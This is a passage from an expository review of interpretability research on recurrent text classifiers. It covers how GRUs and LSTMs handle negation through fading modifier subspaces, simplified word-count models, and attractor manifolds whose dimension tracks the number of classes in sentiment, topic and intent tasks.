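The word right after a modifier corresponds to the row for zero tokens and receives the full deflection. At the sixth word after the modifier, 15% of the deflection remains in the first component and 31% in the second. By the eleventh word, even the second component has lost nine-tenths of its deflection.

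In their discussion, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the scope of a modifier, the stretch of text it affects, as "a few words". This fits the measured time constants much better than their other estimate, "tens of tokens", which the measurements do not support. To keep even a tenth of its deflection after 20 tokens, a component would need a time constant of about 8.7, twice the average of the slower component.

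A negator's useful span may be even shorter. If its initial deflection is just strong enough to reverse the next word exactly, and its effect is proportional to the deflection, it stops reversing words once the deflection has halved, which takes 1.8 tokens in the first component and 3.0 in the second. After that, it can only weaken them. A stronger initial deflection would reverse words for longer, but would also exaggerate the reversal of the first word.

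Linguistic estimates of scope vary, partly because some count words and others follow sentence structure. To classify emotions in short online posts, Strohm and Klinger, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations* (2018), used a "next-2" rule, in which a negator marks the two words after it. The GRU's fading deflection matches this rule reasonably well. However, *Sentiment Analysis* notes that researchers often assume the scope runs to the next punctuation mark or the end of the sentence. That span can easily exceed ten words.

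In the sentence "I did not find the food at this new place on the corner very good", "good" is the twelfth word after "not". At the average time constants, less than 8% of either component remains by then. Unless another word renews the deflection, the network will process "good" almost as if "not" were absent. The words in between could renew it, because they also move the state, but the measurement with padding tokens excludes this effect.

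### Removing the modifier subspace

The barcodes show that modifier words could change how the network processes later words, but they don't show that the network depends on this when it classifies reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether it does by removing the modifier subspace from the hidden state at every step. They used three components for this test and left the rest of the state and all the weights unchanged.

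One experiment compared three short reviews. The first was "This movie is awesome. I like it." The second added "extremely" and "definitely", and the third negated both sentences. The intact GRU scored the emphatic version highest and the negated version lowest. When the modifier subspace was removed, the three scores followed nearly the same path, so the network had lost the effects of the modifiers but still added up the valence words. Removing three random directions instead had no visible effect.

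The results on the full test set were similar. Removing random directions barely changed accuracy, while removing the modifier subspace lowered it by about as much as shuffling the words. Some of this loss may be unrelated to negation, because the GRU also uses these directions to emphasise the opening words of a review. The size of the loss is also hard to interpret because the network learned its weights for valence words alongside the modifiers. Removing the modifiers may therefore leave it less accurate than a bag-of-words model that learned its weights without them.

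The random control is weaker than it looks because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually contains only a tiny part of the state's movement, so removing three of them hardly disturbs the network. A stricter control would remove three directions that are about as active as the modifier components but do not change the input Jacobian. The three short reviews partly make up for the weak control, since removing the modifier components disrupted the processing of modifiers but left the counting of valence words intact. General damage to the hidden state would probably have affected both.

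### Gated and vanilla networks

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated several of these analyses on an LSTM trained on the same reviews. The LSTM closely resembled the GRU in the distribution of changes in its input Jacobian, its path after a modifier word, the arrangement of modifiers in a plane, and the barcodes for "not", "the" and "extremely". They report similar results for the update-gate RNN. The removal test and the time constants come from the GRU, so the evidence that the subspace is necessary and that its effects last only a few words is strongest for that network.

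The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace. It gave "awesome" almost the same score whether "extremely", "not" or nothing came before it, and the same was true of "awful". This is consistent with shuffling the words having little effect on the network.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that vanilla RNNs can represent the mechanism but are hard to train. Two tanh units are enough to show that gates are not necessary. A small change in a tanh unit's input changes its activity by the same amount if its total input is 0, but by only 0.07 times as much if its total input is 2. Suppose that "bad" adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the input of both units, and that the readout subtracts the first unit's activity from the second's. If the first unit's input is normally 0 and the second's is 2, "bad" changes the score by $-\varepsilon + 0.07\varepsilon = -0.93\varepsilon$. If "not" swaps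 these two inputs, "bad" changes the score by $+0.93\varepsilon$.

Other units would have to cancel the temporary change in score that the swap causes, and the swap would have to fade at the right speed. Training would have to coordinate all of this using only one label per review. Gates already multiply one signal by another, so they give the network a more direct way to let one word change the effect of the next.

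### Fast modifiers and slow sentiment

Negation and emphasis depend on activity that fades within a few tokens, while the verdict depends on activity that lasts for a whole review. If the network kept "not" in a mode with a time constant of 1,000 tokens, a single "not" in the first sentence would affect every opinion after it. Instead, the modifier's activity changes how the next word shifts the verdict and then fades, while its effect on the verdict remains. Aitken and colleagues likewise describe modifier processing as building on the line attractor.

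In the Yelp GRU, the two modifier components come from PCA and are not eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian. Several fast modes may contribute to each component, and its time constant describes how quickly deflections along it fade. For the artificial language, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo identified the modes themselves.

The modifier directions also show why variance is a poor guide to importance. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that the deflections caused by modifiers do not appear in the top two principal components of the hidden states, and they located them only by looking for changes in the input Jacobian. An analysis restricted to those two components would have captured the line attractor but missed negation.

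As an invented example, suppose a 175-word review contains five modifiers, each of which deflects the state by 1 unit along a direction with a time constant of 4.3 tokens. If the deflections do not overlap, their average squared size over the review is about 0.08. If positions along the line have a standard deviation of 5, their variance is 25, more than 300 times as large. PCA would rank the modifier direction very low because the state is rarely displaced along it, even though each displacement could reverse the effect of an important word.

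The modifier directions also contribute little to the score directly, because they are orthogonal to the line attractor, which runs roughly along the readout. Checking which directions the readout uses would therefore miss them as well. They affect the score by changing how the next word changes the total.

### Combinations that remain untested

Double negation is the most obvious untested case. The artificial language ruled out a second "not" within four tokens of the first, and the search for modifiers in the Yelp GRU always started from the line attractor. The two-variable example suggests that adding deflections would fail. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a first "not" sets the deflection to −2, and a second one immediately after changes it to −3.6. The effect of "good" is then multiplied by −2.6 instead of +1, so the second "not" strengthens the first instead of cancelling it. A real GRU is nonlinear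 and may respond differently to "not" when its state is already off the line. Computing the barcode after "never not" or a similar phrase would test this.

In "not only delicious but cheap", "not" should not reverse "delicious", so "only" has to undo the deflection caused by "not" before "delicious" arrives. "Only" should not have this effect when it appears without "not", so a list of single modifier words and their barcodes cannot show whether the network has learned the exception. In the artificial language, doubling and flipping give "not extremely good" a value of −2, whereas an English speaker may use the phrase to mean that something is fairly good.

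A test of long-scope negation needs real words between the negator and the word it negates. If the GRU relied only on a fading deflection, its errors should increase with the number of words in between, even when the grammar makes clear what "not" applies to. Words that modify an earlier word are also difficult, because the earlier word has already changed the total. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo predict that a network that also processes text in reverse would reveal these backward modifiers, such as the ending "-less" in "soulless".

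The network could misclassify these phrases even if it has the means to process them. *How Language Models Process Negation*, a study of large language models rather than recurrent sentiment classifiers, found components that handled negation correctly even in models that often answered questions about it wrongly. Attention in the late layers promoted simple shortcuts, and disabling the modules responsible greatly improved accuracy. A test of double negation in a GRU should therefore measure the deflection and the input Jacobian after each word, as well as the final score.

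## Rebuilding the classifier from its parts

If a gated network classifies reviews mainly with a running total and a few fading modifier effects, a simple model made of those parts should do nearly as well. The most direct way to build one is to copy the network's linear rule and run that instead of the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried this with an LSTM in 2019, and the copy was much less accurate than the LSTM, presumably because small errors accumulated over each document. A linear model trained on the labels did far better than the copy, so the linear form was not the main problem. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore took only the form of their simple model from the network and learned its weights from labelled reviews.

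### A formula for the effect of context

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated the input Jacobian just after a modifier word by

$$J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J_{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \bigl((h^{\text{mod}}-h^*)^{\top} m^p\bigr)\,A^p.$$

The first term, the input Jacobian at a point $h^*$ on the line, gives the effect of each word when no modifier is active. Each $m^p$ is a direction in state space, so the bracket is a single number, the size of the deflection along that direction. Like the input Jacobian, the matrix $A^p$ has one column per vocabulary word, and it gives the change in each word's effect per unit of deflection.

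The formula is bilinear because it multiplies the deflection by the next word. The two-variable network in the previous section is a special case with one term, in which a modifier changes every word's effect by the same proportion.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted $m^p$ and $A^p$ by regression to the GRU's Jacobians after each modifier word. One term captured 83% of the variation, two captured 96% and three captured 98%. They measured this on the modifier words they used for the fit, and each $A^p$ has as many entries as the Jacobian, so a test on new modifier words would be more convincing. The percentages also include changes that don't affect the score, as does the norm used to pick out the modifier words.

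### From the formula to a word-count model

Multiplying the formula by the readout vector $w$ turns it into a statement about the score. The first term becomes $w^{\top}J_{\text{inp}}(h^*)$, a list with one number per vocabulary word, which plays the same role as the weights $\beta$ in a bag-of-words model. Each $w^{\top}A^p$ becomes a second list of weights, $\beta^p_{\text{mod}}$, which matter only while a modifier is active. Since deflections fade roughly exponentially, each modifier word needs just a strength $\alpha$ and a time constant $\tau$. The resulting model is

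$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\beta_t + c_t \sum_{p=1}^{3}\beta^{p}_{\text{mod},t}\Bigr), \qquad c_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_s\, e^{-(t-s)/\tau_s},$$

where $\beta_t$ is the weight of the word at position $t$, and $s$ runs over the positions of the modifier words up to that point.

The table uses the review "Not bad at all, good value" as an example. The weights are invented, with one modifier weight per word, no bias, and $\alpha = -2$ and $\tau = 4$ for "not".

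| Word | Ordinary weight | Active modifier, $c_t$ | Modifier weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −1.0 | −1.56 | −0.9 | +0.40 |
| at, all | 0 | −1.21, −0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| good | +0.8 | −0.74 | +0.6 | +0.36 |
| value | 0 | −0.57 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to +0.76, so the model correctly classifies the review as positive, whereas the ordinary weights alone would give −0.2. However, "not" also reduces the contribution of "good" by more than half, even though it doesn't negate "good" in this review. The model has no representation of grammar, so a modifier acts on the words that follow it until its effect fades.

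In the published formula, the same $c_t$ multiplies all three modifier weights of a word, so only their sum matters, and one list of weights would do as well as three. An index may be missing, but the stated number of parameters also allows only one strength and one time constant per modifier word. If the formula is right as printed, the model corresponds to the bilinear formula with one term rather than three. All modifiers would then share one pattern of effects and differ only in strength and duration, so "zero" could not act mostly on "stars" while "not" acts mostly on "great".

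### The first and last words of a review

The GRU also gives extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review. Its initial state is learned, and training placed it far from the line attractor, which surprised Maheswaranathan and Sussillo. The state's barcode resembled that of "extremely". It lies far along both modifier components, so the GRU starts each review as if it had just processed an intensifier. At the average time constants for modifier words, most of this emphasis would be gone after ten words.

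Removing the two modifier components from the initial state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points (68 reviews) and training accuracy by 0.23 points (1,150 reviews). Removing two random directions had no effect on accuracy.

The emphasis at the end comes from a different mechanism. A valence word changes the score strongly at first, and over about 50 tokens its effect shrinks to a lasting value. Two modes of the recurrent Jacobian, with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens, produce most of the temporary excess. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed these modes, the excess shrank or disappeared. A word that comes $k$ tokens before the end therefore adds roughly

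$$v + a\,e^{-k/20} + b\,e^{-k/7}$$

to the final score, where $v$ is its lasting effect and $a$ and $b$ are its temporary effects through the two modes. For a word in the middle of a long review, only $v$ remains by the time the network gives its verdict. The last 20 or so words still have some of their excess.

This emphasis follows from the linear rule and from a readout that overlaps with two modes of moderate speed. It requires no interaction between words and no information about where the review ends.

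Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 padding tokens to every review to let the excess decay. This padding leaves about 8% of the slower component and almost none of the faster one. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy fell by 0.2 points, or 1,000 reviews. The drop in test accuracy could be chance if padding changed more than about a hundred classifications, correcting some and making others wrong. The drop in training accuracy is much harder to attribute to chance, although the network had already learned from those reviews.

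### How much of the gap the parts close

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained five augmented models. Those that include modifiers use 400 modifier words. In the simpler versions, a modifier or a document edge rescales the ordinary word weights, while in the others it has its own weights. The table gives test accuracies. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the bag-of-words model and the best recurrent network on each dataset, which is the GRU on Yelp and the LSTM on IMDB.

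| Model | Yelp | Share of gap | IMDB | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 0% | 89.47% | 0% |
| + document edges | 93.99% | 19% | 89.57% | 5% |
| + document edges, separate weights | 94.37% | 35% | 89.60% | 6% |
| + modifiers | 94.76% | 52% | 89.90% | 20% |
| + modifiers, separate weights | 95.40% | 81% | 90.68% | 57% |
| + both, separate weights | 95.63% | 91% | 90.75% | 60% |
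| GRU | 95.84% | 100% | 89.63% | 8% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 65% | 91.59% | 100% |

The smallest version with modifiers is perhaps the most impressive, because it closes half the gap on Yelp by adding only 800 parameters, a strength and a time constant for each modifier word, to a model with about 90,000 word weights. The full model has six weights for every word in the vocabulary, so part of its further gain may come from flexibility that has little to do with the GRU's mechanism.

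On Yelp, separate weights for document edges add 0.80 points to the bag-of-words model, but only 0.23 points once the model includes modifiers. Modifiers must therefore be able to supply much of what the edge weights contribute on their own. The 0.23-point gain is close to the 0.17 and 0.05 points that the GRU lost in the two experiments on edge effects.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo claim in their abstract that the simple models recover more than 90% of the network's advantage. This is true on Yelp but not on IMDB, where the full model beats the GRU by 1.1 points but closes only 60% of the gap to the LSTM. The IMDB GRU was barely better than counting words, so it probably made little use of modifiers, and a model that outperforms it does not describe it well. The LSTM evidently learned something the full model lacks, or learned the same things better.

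The 60% also depends on which IMDB networks one uses for comparison. In the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the bag-of-words model was more accurate on IMDB than every recurrent network, so there would be no gap to close. The Yelp figure is steadier and would stay at about 91% with the 2019 bag-of-words accuracy.

### What matching accuracy shows

The Yelp result shows that word weights, fading modifiers and edge effects are enough to classify reviews almost as accurately as the GRU. Much of the GRU's lead over word counting can therefore be matched without anything more elaborate, such as sentence structure. But the augmented models learned from the reviewers' labels, not the GRU's outputs, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that the GRU works the same way.

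Counting short phrases is one such method. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built the Yelp dataset with 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews. Their linear classifier, trained on counts of the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words, reached 95.64% accuracy, 0.01 points from the full augmented model's accuracy. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, trained a linear classifier on the average of learned word vectors. Adding vectors for pairs of neighbouring words raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.8% to 95.7%.

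Neither classifier has a hidden state that updates with each word, so neither has a line attractor or a deflection that fades. A phrase counter instead has a separate weight for "not bad". Joulin and colleagues doubted whether sentiment analysis was a suitable test of what deep networks can do.

The augmented model also differs from the GRU in how it emphasises the last words of a document, a difference that its accuracy doesn't reflect. It places a marker at the end and lets the marker's influence decay backwards through the text, which a GRU that reads from left to right cannot do.

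Equal accuracy does not even mean equal verdicts. The GRU misclassifies 4.16% of test reviews and the full model 4.37%. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, they disagree on about 80 of the 38,000 reviews, and if the mistakes never overlap, they disagree on about 3,240. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposes a measure for such cases, error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

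Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of examples on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. For the GRU and the full model, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 91.8%, so an observed agreement of 92% would be barely higher than expected from independent mistakes. Their accuracies allow any $\kappa$ from about −0.04 to 0.97, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report how much the models' mistakes overlap, which is needed to calculate it. A large difference in accuracy also forces $\kappa$ to be low (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, 2025), but that limit hardly matters here because the two models have similar accuracies.

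Agreement can also be high when accuracies differ. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares small language models with much larger ones. On two benchmarks, the small models did no better than chance and the large models did much better, yet the two sets of predictions were strongly correlated. A simplified model can therefore be a poor classifier and still track the original closely.

Agreement on every test review would be stronger evidence, but two mechanisms can give the same answers on ordinary reviews and different answers on unusual ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that networks with simplified internal representations behaved like the originals on familiar data but less like them on new kinds of data, where they often did worse. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* used inputs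 beyond the training range to reveal different solutions among networks trained on the same task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures that produce the same input-output behaviour. Long-scope negation would be a good test for sentiment, since a phrase counter limited to five words must miss it, while a fading modifier should fail gradually.

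Interventions would test the mechanism more directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a simplified stand-in for a network may have features the network lacks. It suggests treating the stand-in as a causal model and checking whether its parts correspond to parts of the network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did half of this check by removing the modifier subspace from the Yelp GRU. The other half would be to set every modifier strength in the trained full model to zero, without refitting the word weights. If the modifiers do the same job in the full model as in the GRU, the full model should lose about as much accuracy as the GRU did, and mostly on the same reviews.

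## Attractors with more than one dimension

A classifier that separates positive reviews from negative ones needs to store only one number, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that it stores this number along a line. Aitken and colleagues (online October 2020, ICLR 2021) studied tasks that require more than one number, training LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate RNNs to sort texts by topic, predict star ratings and detect emotions. They found that the hidden states stay close to an attractor manifold, a continuous set of slow points, whose dimension matches the number of separate quantities the network must store for the task.

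### Why N classes need N − 1 numbers

To choose among $N$ classes, a network converts its scores $y_1, \dots, y_N$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j}}.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, so the probabilities stay the same. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, and $N$ scores have $N-1$ independent differences. A network that kept a separate running total for each class would therefore store one more number than necessary.

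The same argument gives the angles between the readout vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the rows of the readout matrix. Any component that all the readouts share adds the same amount to every score, so we can subtract it, and the remaining vectors sum to zero. If the classes are equally common and equally hard to tell apart, symmetry suggests that the readouts have the same length $r$ and that every pair forms the same angle $\theta$. Then

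$$0 = \Bigl\lVert \sum_{k} w_k \Bigr\rVert^2 = N r^2 + N(N-1)\,r^2\cos\theta, \qquad \theta = \arccos\!\left(\frac{-1}{N-1}\right).$$

With two classes, the angle between the readouts is 180°, which corresponds to the line attractor. With three, the angle between any two readouts is 120°, so they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With four, it is 109.5°, and they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. These shapes are called regular simplexes. With ten classes, the simplex has nine dimensions and the angle is 96.4°.

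Suppose there are three classes, the readouts have length 1, and each word that favours class $k$ moves the state by $w_k$. Three words for class 1 and one word for class 2 bring the state to $3w_1 + w_2$. The scores are then 2.5, −0.5 and −2, and their differences are 1.5 times the differences between the word counts 3, 1 and 0. One word for each class would return the state to its starting point, because $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$. The state therefore doesn't retain the evidence that all the classes have in common, which wouldn't affect the softmax output anyway.

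This also explains why the states fill a simplex. The simplex has one corner for each class, which the state reaches when all $L$ words in a document favour that class. Every other document leaves the state between these corners.

Aitken and colleagues first tested the rule on synthetic documents. Each word was evidence for one class or for none, and the label was the class with the most evidence. With $N$ classes, for $N$ up to ten, the attractor manifold had $N-1$ dimensions. They found the same pattern in AG News, which contains news articles on four topics, and in DBPedia, which contains encyclopedia entries sorted by subject. The manifold was a triangle for three topics and a tetrahedron for four.

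A regular simplex with $n$ corners fits into $d$ dimensions only if $n \le d+1$. Alcala and Andreeva (2026) discuss this limit for classifiers in general in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) adds balanced classes and consistent labels to the conditions for a perfect simplex, so the simplex result does not carry over directly to a language model that chooses among a whole vocabulary.

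### Star ratings need a plane

By the same count, a scale of one to five stars would need four dimensions. Aitken and colleagues found only two, which they interpret as sentiment and intensity. The network doesn't need four independent score differences because the ratings have an order, so evidence for five stars is usually also evidence for four stars over one star.

To see why one dimension is too few, number the ratings $k = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ and suppose that the score of each is

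$$y_k = s\,k - q\,k^2.$$

Here $s$ is the running sentiment. $q$ increases with words such as "okay" or "average", which suggest middle ratings, and decreases with words that suggest either extreme. A review with $s = 3$ and $q = 1.5$ scores highest for four stars, while one with $s = 3$ and $q = 0.5$ scores highest for five. A network that stored only $s$ would have to give both reviews the same rating.

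A line could still produce all five ratings, since each rating could correspond to a segment of it. But it would not distinguish a review that contains no opinions from one that repeatedly calls the food average. Both have a sentiment near zero, although only the second is strong evidence for three stars.

With three ratings, $k$ is −1, 0 or 1, and the network still needs both $s$ and $q$, so the ordered task uses as many dimensions as three unrelated topics would. With only positive and negative reviews, $k$ is −1 or 1, so $k^2$ is always 1. The second term then subtracts the same amount from each score, which doesn't change the softmax output, and the plane reduces to a line.

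### Two emotion labels form a square

A text can express several emotions or none, so an emotion detector calculates a separate probability for each label from its score $y_k$, $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-y_k})$. Adding a constant to every score now changes every probability, so no score is redundant and $N$ labels need $N$ numbers.

Aitken and colleagues trained networks on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with emotion labels. With two labels, the attractor manifold was a square. Its corners correspond to neither emotion, only the first, only the second, and both. Three independent labels would give a cube, and $N$ labels a hypercube with $2^N$ corners.

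One could also treat the four combinations of two emotions as four exclusive classes, which would allow a tetrahedron. The third dimension would store any evidence for or against a combination beyond what the separate totals for the two emotions capture. If words provide evidence for each emotion separately, there is no such evidence to store.

### Predicting the dimension from word counts

Aitken and colleagues also showed that word counts from the training set can predict the manifold's dimension before any network is trained. They used latent semantic analysis, an older method that uses singular value decomposition to break a table of each document's word counts into independent patterns. The singular values measure each pattern's strength.

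The table illustrates the idea with invented counts of how many times a word appears in 100 reviews of each rating.

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| bad | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| okay | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| good | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| great | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

After we subtract each row's average, all five rows are combinations of two patterns. One is $(-2,-1,0,1,2)$, which rises steadily with the rating, and the other is $(-2,1,2,1,-2)$, which peaks in the middle. The row for "great" is twice the rising pattern, "okay" is the peaked pattern, and "good" is the sum of the two. The decomposition therefore has two nonzero singular values. Their squares are 160 and 42, so the patterns account for 79% and 21% of the variation. If the columns were instead five unrelated topics, each with its own characteristic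 word of equal frequency, four patterns would each account for 25%.

In real data, thousands of words follow the patterns only roughly, so researchers have to decide which singular values are small enough to ignore. Word counts also don't record word order. Researchers can use them to predict how many running totals will be useful to a classifier, but not the extra directions in which a gated network briefly stores a word such as "not".

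### Four ways to measure dimension

Researchers who say that the hidden states occupy two dimensions have chosen a definition of dimension, and other definitions can give different numbers. Let $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the hidden states along their principal components. The variance threshold counts how many components are needed to reach a fixed share of the total, usually 95%:

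$$d_{95} = \min\Bigl\{\,d : \sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i \ge 0.95 \sum_i v_i \Bigr\}.$$

The participation ratio avoids a cutoff:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i v_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $D$ if $D$ variances are equal and the rest are zero, and small additional variances change it only slightly. The two patterns in the table of star ratings have a participation ratio of 1.49 and a $d_{95}$ of 2. Using a threshold of 75% instead of 95% would give a dimension of 1.

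The other two measures depend on how densely the states surround one another. In a $d$-dimensional set, the number of neighbours within distance $\rho$ of a state grows roughly as $\rho^d$. The nearest-neighbour estimate uses $T_j(h)$, the distance from state $h$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour:

$$\hat d(h) = \left[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\ln\frac{T_m(h)}{T_j(h)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of neighbours, and one averages the result over many states. The correlation dimension uses $C(\rho)$, the share of all pairs of states that lie within distance $\rho$ of each other:

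$$d_{\text{corr}} = \lim_{\rho \to 0} \frac{\ln C(\rho)}{\ln \rho}.$$

With a finite number of states, researchers estimate this limit from the slope of $\ln C(\rho)$ against $\ln \rho$ over a range of small distances.

The table gives the values for four simple shapes.

| Set of states | $d_{95}$ | Participation ratio | Neighbour-based measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled equilateral triangle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
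| Circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat strip, ten times as long as it is wide | 1 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Two directions with variance 1 and 254 with variance 0.001 | 144 | 2.5 | Depends on the distance |

A circle is one-dimensional because a state on it can only move forwards or backwards, but it spans a plane, so PCA needs two components to describe it. PCA also misses the width of the narrow strip because nearly all the variance lies along its length. In the last row, a little noise in each of 254 directions adds up to 11% of the total variance, which raises $d_{95}$ from 2 to 144. Neighbour-based measures would pick up the noise at short distances and the plane at longer ones.

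*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* uses the 95% threshold because earlier work found that it fit the data best in classification tasks. That justification is weak if the same threshold is then used as evidence for the $N-1$ rule. The threshold also undercounts dimensions when there are many classes. For example, a regular simplex with 101 equally common corners has 100 dimensions with 1% of the variance each, but the threshold counts only 95 of them.

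The participation ratio also depends on the number of samples. For $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded units, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The formula assumes that all three quantities are large. In an artificial network we can observe every unit, so the term $1/Q$ disappears if the question concerns that particular network. With 100 independent states, the estimate for a true value of 20 would then be about 17. Consecutive states from one review are far from independent, so a thousand tokens from ten reviews may carry much less information than a thousand separate samples. Chun and colleagues give a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias.

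### The simplex under regularization

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the same simplex in deep classifiers generally, not only recurrent networks, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). Late in training, the last-layer activity for all examples of a class converges to a single point, and the points for different classes form a regular simplex. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues proved that this arrangement is optimal in a simplified model with balanced classes. The model treats the last layer's activity as freely adjustable and limits only the average squared size of that activity and of the readouts.

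We would therefore expect a triangle of final hidden states from almost any good three-class classifier, so the triangle alone is not evidence of a memory. Evidence of a memory would require slow points across the triangle, including its interior, where the state has to stay while the document's class is still undecided.

A network can pick the right class with fewer than $N-1$ dimensions, but the correct class then has a smaller lead over the runner-up. For example, seven readouts of equal length could point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and a state along one of them would still give that class the highest score. For a state and readouts of length 1, the correct class leads by 0.38 in the plane and by 1.17 in the six-dimensional simplex. In the plane, the state or the readouts would have to be about three times as long to give the same lead.

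Regularization can make such a compromise worthwhile. Aitken and colleagues found that stronger L2 regularization, which penalises squared weights, flattened the tetrahedron of the four-class AG News networks into a square. With vectors of length 1, this reduces the lead from 1.33 to 1, but the network then maintains two running totals instead of three, which may need smaller recurrent weights. The $N-1$ rule therefore applies to networks whose training objective favours keeping the last dimension.

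Theorists have found a similar effect in deep networks without recurrence. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that when the penalty applies to many layers, the best solutions can use fewer dimensions than neural collapse does. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended this to cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise. They found that neural collapse is more prevalent in the loss landscape than other solutions, and argued that this is why training so often leads to it even when better solutions exist. A recurrent network resembles a deep network that uses the same weights at every layer, but neither proof covers that case.

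### Seven intents in four or five dimensions

In a 2024 study, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo tested the rule on intent detection using SNIPS, a set of 14,484 requests to a voice assistant. The requests cover seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather, in roughly equal numbers. Their 2026 study, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, extends the analysis and adds a less balanced dataset.

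For the seven classes of SNIPS requests, the rule predicts six dimensions. In networks with 20 hidden units and word vectors of length 10, the GRU and the vanilla RNN had four dimensions by the 95% threshold, and the LSTM had five. The number varied with the size of the hidden layer and of the word vectors. Some networks with fewer than six dimensions were no less accurate, so classifying the requests evidently doesn't require a full simplex.

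The final states still formed a group for each intent. To measure how well groups separate, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used the silhouette score, the average over all states of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Here $a$ is a state's average distance to the other states in its own cluster, and $b$ is its average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for states on a boundary. When an algorithm divided the final states into seven clusters, the scores ranged from 0.72 for the vanilla RNNs to 0.81 for one of the LSTMs. Scores for all the states visited during the requests were only about 0.5, as expected for states still moving away from a common starting point.

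Each cluster lay close to the direction of one readout, with an average cosine between 0.93 and 0.96. The cluster centres were at similar distances from the initial state. In a GRU with 16 units, for example, the mean distance was 4.75 with a standard deviation of 0.56. These are properties of a regular simplex, but seven points in five dimensions cannot all be the same distance apart, so some intents must be closer together than others.

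The search found a few separate attractors with saddles between them, rather than a continuous manifold of fixed points like the one Aitken and colleagues described.

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

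All four networks have fewer attractors than intents. If the 16-unit GRU ran long enough without input, its states would probably settle at three points, too few to represent seven intents. The network must therefore produce its output before its states settle.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues call this arrangement unexpected, but it need not contradict an attractor manifold. Most of the slow rings that Ságodi and colleagues found had a similar arrangement. The search by Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues accepted only states with $\tfrac12\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$ below $10^{-8}$, which move by less than 0.00014 per token. A request such as "What is the weather forecast for Garrison" has seven words. Over that request, a state that drifted by 0.01 per token would move by only 0.07, about 1.5% of the distance to a typical cluster, but its value in the search would be 5,000 times the threshold.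 The search could therefore have missed a surface that is slow enough for the task.

The eigenvalues at the saddles would help decide between the two explanations. If the unstable eigenvalues are only slightly above 1, the states drift slowly and can hold intermediate positions for the length of a request. If they are well above 1, the states move into one region within a few words, and the network behaves more like a set of switches.

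### Rare intents lose their corners

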